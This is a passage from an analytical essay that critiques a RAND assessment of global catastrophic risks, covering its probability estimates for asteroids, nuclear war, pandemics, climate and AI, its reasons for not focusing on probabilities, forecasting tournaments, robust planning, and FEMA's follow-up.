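| Hazard | Likelihood in the assessment | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 meters across | Every 100 years or so | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 meters across | Every 100,000 years or so | 0.03% |
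| Asteroid about 3 kilometers across | Every 10 million years or so | 0.0003% |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to above 80% this century | 26% if the risk is 1% a year |
| Natural pandemic like COVID-19 | Possibly every 25 to 50 years | 45–70% |
| Warming above 4°C | Under 1% this century | No separate estimate |
| AI catastrophe | No figure adopted | No figure adopted |

The asteroid estimates are the least uncertain. In a chart that the chapter reproduces, the uncertainty in each return period is about a factor of two. Only the largest of the three asteroid sizes would cause global devastation. For that size, the long-run average probably overstates the risk over 30 years, because astronomers have found most asteroids more than a kilometer across that could hit Earth, and none poses a danger for a century or more. The remaining risk comes from undiscovered asteroids and from comets, which are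 harder to detect. The assessment estimates that a comet impact is less than 1 percent as likely as an asteroid impact.

#### Nuclear war

The summary gives a range from "negligible to greater than 80%" for nuclear war this century. The table of estimates in the nuclear chapter contains nothing that high. Its largest figure is about 54 percent by 2100, from the mathematician Martin Hellman, who put the annual risk at around 1 percent. Over 77 years this gives

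1 − 0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 54 percent.

Hellman's full range is 0.3 to 3 percent a year, which compounds to roughly 21 to 90 percent by 2100. The 80 percent figure may come from the upper part of that range, but the chapter doesn't show how the team obtained it.

Other forecasts in the table are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the risks. The specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.83 percent. For extinction by 2100, their estimates were 0.55 and 0.074 percent.

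Part of the gap reflects different questions, since Hellman estimated the chance of a large-scale war, while the institute asked about catastrophe and extinction. The estimates from the two groups that answered the same question about 2050 still differ by a factor of four. The table also gives Toby Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war as 0.01 percent. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts it at about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent, so the table's figure appears to be too low by a factor of ten.

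#### Pandemics

Gerstein and Espinosa estimate that natural pandemics will become two to four times as frequent. Their baseline is the century between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, so a pandemic like COVID-19 would come every 25 to 50 years. One interval between two pandemics is very little evidence for a rate, and neither pandemic threatened human extinction.

The chapter cites other researchers for the extreme cases. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the annual extinction risk from biological warfare at 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 20,000 over a century. That is less than 1/600 of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate covers more causes, and his definition of existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, but these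 differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that their models used historical data and left out the main future danger, technology that could make advanced biological weapons widely available.

The historical record also provides little information about extreme events, because their probability depends on the shape of the distribution. Ord argued that pandemics follow a power law, in which the chance of at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). If α were 0.5, pandemics killing at least 100 million people would be only about three times rarer than those killing at least 10 million. The largest pandemics would then account for most of the expected deaths, even if none had appeared in the record.

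Influenza estimates in the same chapter imply a much steeper decline. They give a 1 percent annual chance of a pandemic that kills at least 8 people in 10,000, and less than 0.02 percent for one as deadly as 1918, which killed at least 111 in 10,000. The probability therefore falls at least 50-fold as the death rate rises about 14-fold. The RAND team doesn't choose between the two rates of decline, so a planner can't use its figure for pandemics like COVID-19 to work out how likely a far worse one is.

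### Climate change and Pielke's reading

For climate change, the assessment gives probabilities for different levels of warming but leaves open what their effects would be. The climate chapter takes its figures from a United Nations report that assumes countries keep their current policies and their commitments under the Paris Agreement. On that assumption, warming this century has a 93 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, a 20 percent chance of exceeding 3°C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 4°C. The chapter's text gives the last figure as "less than 1%" instead.

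This estimate is conditional, and the condition became less likely to hold in January 2025, when the United States, one of the largest emitters, began withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. The chapter also projects warming of 2 to 3°C by 2100 in one place and by the middle of the century in another. The earlier date is probably a mistake, because it would put the chance of 4°C by 2100 well above 1 percent.

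Besides rising temperatures, particular breakdowns could also lead to disaster. The probabilities the chapter gives for these are high but extremely uncertain. Estimates of the probability that the West Antarctic ice sheet will irreversibly melt or collapse within 200 years range from 5 to 100 percent, depending on assumptions about emissions and how much warming the ice can withstand. The team concludes that there is a "low, but not zero" probability that the warming now projected for 2050 or 2100 would threaten civilization or human existence.

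In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2024) praised the assessment and drew the firmer conclusion that "climate change is not an existential risk". He presented the risks as local and regional, quoting a passage that says any one mechanism of harm might not amount to a global catastrophe. He didn't quote a later part of the same passage, which adds that many disasters together could.

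Pielke also took the chapter to rule out a catastrophic health risk over a century. The chapter says no published study suggests that a single event would kill a quarter of humanity, a threshold it calls very high. But the RAND team also uses a threshold of 10 million deaths. The chapter cites a projection of 529,000 climate-related deaths a year by 2050, and at that rate the total would pass 10 million in 19 years. Pielke's reading is reasonable if "existential" means extinction, although it treats a low probability as zero. It is much less well supported for global catastrophe.

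The AI chapter seems to contradict him and the climate chapter. In discussing whether AI could contribute to a global environmental catastrophe, it says the chance of humans causing one "seems high as it is".

### What later AI evidence can show

In 2024 Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe and little rigorous modeling. They cite surveys in which machine learning researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent in 2022. In a separate study, 80 participants, 32 of them with AI expertise, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. The team treats these estimates as opinions and adopts none of them. The three surveys of researchers set no deadline, so they don't give a probability for the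 30-year period Congress asked about.

AI's risk is hard to estimate partly because AI mostly acts through other hazards. To work out how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, an analyst would need the probability of such a war in a world with AI and in one without it. If nobody can estimate either probability reliably, the difference is even less certain.

The chapter finds no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years. This finding needs to be read as carefully as the chapter's confidence ratings, because a lack of compelling evidence is not strong evidence that a takeover won't happen.

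Since then, developers and government institutes have tested much more capable systems for dangerous skills, including hacking and help with biological weapons. Such tests can remove some of the reassurance in the 2024 assessment. For example, the pandemic chapter relied on a 2023 RAND study in which a language model made mistakes about which pathogen to choose, where to get it and how to develop a weapon. If a model no longer makes those mistakes, there is one less reason to think an attack is unlikely to succeed.

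An AI system's capability is only one of the conditions for an AI-assisted attack to cause a pandemic. Someone must also want to carry out the attack, get past the system's safeguards, and produce and release the pathogen, which must then keep spreading from person to person. A better result on a capability test can raise the estimated probability of one step, but it doesn't show how likely the others are.

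## Why probabilities were not the main result, and whether the reasons hold

Congress wanted to know how likely each catastrophe was. The original bill would have set up a committee of federal agencies to determine, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, "the likely occurrence of each kind of risk". Willis and colleagues nevertheless made processes and consequences their main subject, and they explain why in a section called "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". They accept that multiplying probability by consequence is often a useful way to calculate risk. Their argument against making such figures the main result has three premises:

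1. For many of these hazards, the evidence is so sparse that any probability estimate would deserve low confidence, and asking experts through a structured elicitation would probably not help.
2. The six hazards arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".
3. When evidence is this poor, storylines in a common format are more useful for making decisions.

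The team's conclusion is modest because it doesn't rule out estimating these probabilities, and the chapters report many estimates. But the argument also has to justify leaving out the cumulative 30-year estimate that Congress had requested.

### Sparse evidence and wide ranges

The team gives AI, supervolcanoes and extreme climate change as examples of hazards with sparse evidence. Supervolcanoes are an odd choice, because the team did estimate the annual probability of a supereruption.

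The case is stronger for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for forecasters to estimate its probability from experience, and that policymakers therefore aren't justified in acting on such an estimate. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that assigning probabilities to rare or unique events is still useful.

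Low confidence could also justify giving a wide range instead of no number. The team does this for consequences, such as in its very wide range for long-term deaths from a supereruption, but doesn't explain why likelihoods need a higher standard. It could reply that planners would learn nothing from a range of almost zero to almost one, and that readers tend to remember the middle of a range and forget its width.

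Whether a range helps depends on the decision. Suppose a program costs C and would prevent losses of L if a catastrophe occurred. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost when

p × L > C, or p > C/L,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe. Imagine a food reserve that costs $1 billion over 30 years and would prevent $100 billion in losses after a nuclear war. It is worth buying if the chance of war is above 1 percent. Hellman's range for the annual risk implies a chance of about 9 to 60 percent over 30 years, so the reserve is worth buying anywhere in that very wide range. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 fall on either side of the threshold, at 3.4 percent for specialists and 0.83 percent for superforecasters. If the reserve would prevent $1 trillion in losses, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent and all of these estimates favor buying it.

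The same arithmetic supports the objection that setting priorities implies probabilities anyway. A government that weighs expected costs and benefits and rejects the first version of the reserve acts as if the chance of war were below 1 percent. But its choice doesn't reveal a precise estimate, and a government that uses a different decision rule may not rely on a probability.

### What forecasting tournaments can elicit

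In a structured elicitation, experts answer precisely worded questions, usually in private at first. They then compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and an analyst combines the results. Willis and colleagues write that this method "would likely fall short" for very new or poorly understood risks, but they cite no study in support.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried something similar in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams whose members tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent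 of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The expert estimates for each individual hazard come from specialists in that hazard.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
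| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

The tournament's estimates for "any cause" are cumulative totals of the kind Congress asked for, although they cover a longer period and more hazards than the RAND assessment. The RAND team knew about the tournament, because it cites Karger and colleagues on what counts as extinction. The team could have reported the totals with low confidence.

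The results also support some of the team's doubts. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' views closer together, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. For the long-run questions, the organizers rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would say, which encourages careful thought but doesn't test their answers against what actually happens.

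A follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), scored the short-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals' accuracy on these questions wasn't clearly related to their estimates of existential risk. Short-term accuracy therefore can't be used to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

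Elicitation therefore doesn't produce a dependable probability of an AI catastrophe, but it does measure how much informed people disagree about each hazard. The groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and a factor of six for AI catastrophe. The RAND report provides no comparable measure across its six hazards.

Analysts also have options besides giving a single probability or no number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best available evidence on AI catastrophe, but recommends additional tools that quantify uncertainty without probabilities.

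### Comparing unlike hazards

Probabilities are useful partly because they let people compare unlike things, as when a homeowner compares the chances of a fire and a flood. The team worries that two equal probabilities could rest on very different evidence, such as ice cores for one and opinions for the other. That is a good reason not to publish the numbers alone, but the team could have shown the difference by putting a rating from its existing confidence scale beside each number.

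A better reason for caution is that some probabilities depend on what people decide. Leaders can change the risk of nuclear war within days, but not how often supervolcanoes erupt. A single figure for each risk would not show this difference, although analysts could give separate figures for different policies.

Willis and colleagues' main finding, that global catastrophic risk will probably increase, also relies on comparing likelihoods. Their table of trends shows the risk increasing for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, constant for supervolcanoes, and constant or decreasing for asteroids and comets. To reach a conclusion about the total, they had to judge that the increases outweigh any decrease. This is easy to accept because the asteroid risk is so small, but calling it small is itself a judgement about probability. The table also lists AI risk as increasing, although they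 write that the uncertainties make its trend difficult to determine with any confidence.

### What storylines add, and what they leave out

The team's example of severe solar storms shows how a storyline can help identify places to intervene. Operators could set the electric grid to shut down automatically when a warning arrives. Utilities could stockpile high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to manufacture, and governments could store enough food to last until the power returns. Planners can identify these options without knowing the probability of a storm, but a utility needs some idea of that probability to decide how many transformers to buy.

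Storylines also help planners run stress tests, in which they imagine a catastrophe unfolding and look for the point where a plan would fail. They can then revise the plan and test it again. The team adds that people tend to think about risks as events, so a storyline may hold their attention better than a probability.

This last advantage can mislead people. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. One group gave a higher probability to a break accompanied by a Soviet invasion of Poland than another group gave to a break alone. The first event cannot be more likely than the second, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Adding details to a story can make it seem more likely even though each one makes it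 less likely. Even a rough probability would help to correct this mistake.

### Plans that work across many futures

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues more generally that when systems are complex and deeply uncertain, relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. Lempert recommends that analysts use several models, learn over time, and work with decisionmakers and the public to develop robust solutions, which perform acceptably across many futures. Because he worked on the 2024 assessment, his paper explains its reasoning but isn't independent support for it.

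One way to find a robust plan is to compare regrets. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available plan could have achieved in that future. The following example uses invented losses for three plans.

| Plan | Loss in a pandemic | Loss if harvests fail | Loss if neither happens | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine program | 40 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
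| General food and power reserves | 60 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| No preparation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The general reserves have the smallest maximum regret and are never far from the best choice, so a planner could choose them without estimating any probabilities.

Probabilities could still reverse the decision. Compared with the reserves, the vaccine program reduces losses by 20 units in a pandemic but increases them by 40 if harvests fail. It therefore has the lower expected loss if a pandemic is more than twice as likely as a harvest failure. The planner needs to know only whether that is true, not the precise probability of either event, but ignoring good evidence about their relative likelihood would waste money.

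Robust planning also depends on which futures the planner includes. Leaving out a three-kilometer asteroid impact because it is too rare is a judgement about probability. Robust planning therefore reduces the need for precise probabilities, but the planner must still judge which futures are plausible. It suits AI or engineered pandemics well, but is a weaker reason to set aside the existing estimates for asteroids.

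### Expected value and the ethics behind the framework

The report's discussion of ethics also affects how it treats expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most overall well-being, fits with this calculation. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that 80 trillion more people could live in the future. If so, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Bostrom has argued on such grounds that reducing existential risk should be a dominant concern. Jason Matheny of RAND, one of the project's advisers, has also argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction is very unlikely.

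The report sets out several objections. The political scientist Joseph Nye warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", in which people today sacrifice too much for those who may live later. Other critics say that a focus on extinction draws attention away from harms that AI and climate change already cause. Contractualists, who base morality on principles people could agree to, might give priority to likely harms to people alive today, especially vulnerable people. Virtue ethicists, who base morality on good character, might do the same. But these views may give too little weight to future people, and they offer less clear guidance on which policies should come first.

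The team wanted a framework that people with any of these views could accept. The framework uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, preparing communities better would help people facing ordinary disasters now and people facing a global catastrophe later.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment does not list this ethical aim among its reasons for avoiding a focus on probabilities, and it would be a weak reason. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can still want to know how likely a disaster is and combine that probability with different values. The ethical disagreement is a better argument against reducing all four kinds of consequence to one measure of value.

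### The chart that guides action

The final chapter plots 13 example hazards on a chart instead of ranking them by probability. The horizontal axis shows how widely the consequences would spread, from regional to global. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, with the weakest at the top. The main recommendations depend on a hazard's position on the chart.

| Position on the chart | Examples | What the team recommends |
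|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, regional effects | Small asteroids, local effects of eruptions, natural hazards made worse by climate change | Use and test existing national response plans |
| Strong evidence, global effects | Natural pandemics, larger asteroids, global effects of very large eruptions | Plan together with other countries |
| Weak evidence | AI, extreme climate change, intentional pandemics | Test plans against many scenarios, and use games and exercises with policymakers |

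For all the hazards, the team also recommends assessing more than deaths when managing the risks and creating a coordinated federal research program. It advises governments to combine several measures and to favor those that help with many hazards, such as civil defense. Equipment for deflecting asteroids, by contrast, has little other use.

Willis and colleagues call the positions on the chart qualitative and based on interpretation, and they give no rule for placing a hazard. The chart also doesn't show likelihood. Natural pandemics and large asteroids therefore receive much the same advice, although by the team's own figures a pandemic like COVID-19 is at least 200,000 times as frequent as impacts by three-kilometer asteroids. A government can reasonably use the chart to choose a type of plan, but not to decide which plan to fund first.

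The recommendations could also favor hazards that researchers understand well. Agencies can start immediately on hazards with strong evidence and regional effects, but these include hurricanes and small asteroids, which are the least likely to cause a global catastrophe. The other hazards require new methods and stronger institutions, which take longer to develop.

Willis and his coauthors anticipated this danger. They warn against looking only "under the lamppost", where the light is good, and say that deeply uncertain hazards can matter greatly for policy. They recommend funding research, making plans that can adapt to new information and choosing measures that also protect against surprises. This is sensible in principle, but they don't propose a minimum budget or a deadline for work on the poorly understood hazards, so agencies could follow the easier recommendations and postpone the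 rest.

### What the government has done since

It is unclear whether DHS and FEMA have completed the strategy and exercise that the Act requires. The strategy must cover people's basic needs, public alerts when a threat is high, supplies of essential goods and help from allied countries. The U.S. Code sets no date for adding the strategy to federal plans. FEMA has one year to hold the exercise after the Secretary of Homeland Security adds the strategy, and the Secretary has another year after the exercise to report to Congress, so a delay in writing the strategy postpones both deadlines.

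The exercise would be part of FEMA's national exercise program, whose results the government does not publish, according to Legis1, a website that summarized a congressional report on the program's exercises. A lack of public results would not show that FEMA had done nothing. According to the same summary, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that FEMA had no formal way to track lessons and corrective actions from exercises. DHS accepted the office's recommendation and introduced a program to track them.

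FEMA's role has become less certain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency has reported staff shortages and insufficient disaster funds. A bill in Congress and the May 2026 recommendations of the president's FEMA Review Council would shift more of the work to states. This could conflict with the Act, which directs planners to assume that a catastrophe has left state and local governments largely inoperable. In September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that essentially redefined "emergency management", as Gardner (2026) reported in *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*.

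RAND has continued to work on catastrophe planning for DHS. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts and four RAND colleagues, 2026) identifies eight factors that can help emergency managers recognize early that a disaster may become catastrophic, and suggests questions for them to ask before and during an incident. This is closer to the practical planning Congress wanted than a probability estimate would be, but the study's public summary does not mention the Act or the 2024 assessment.
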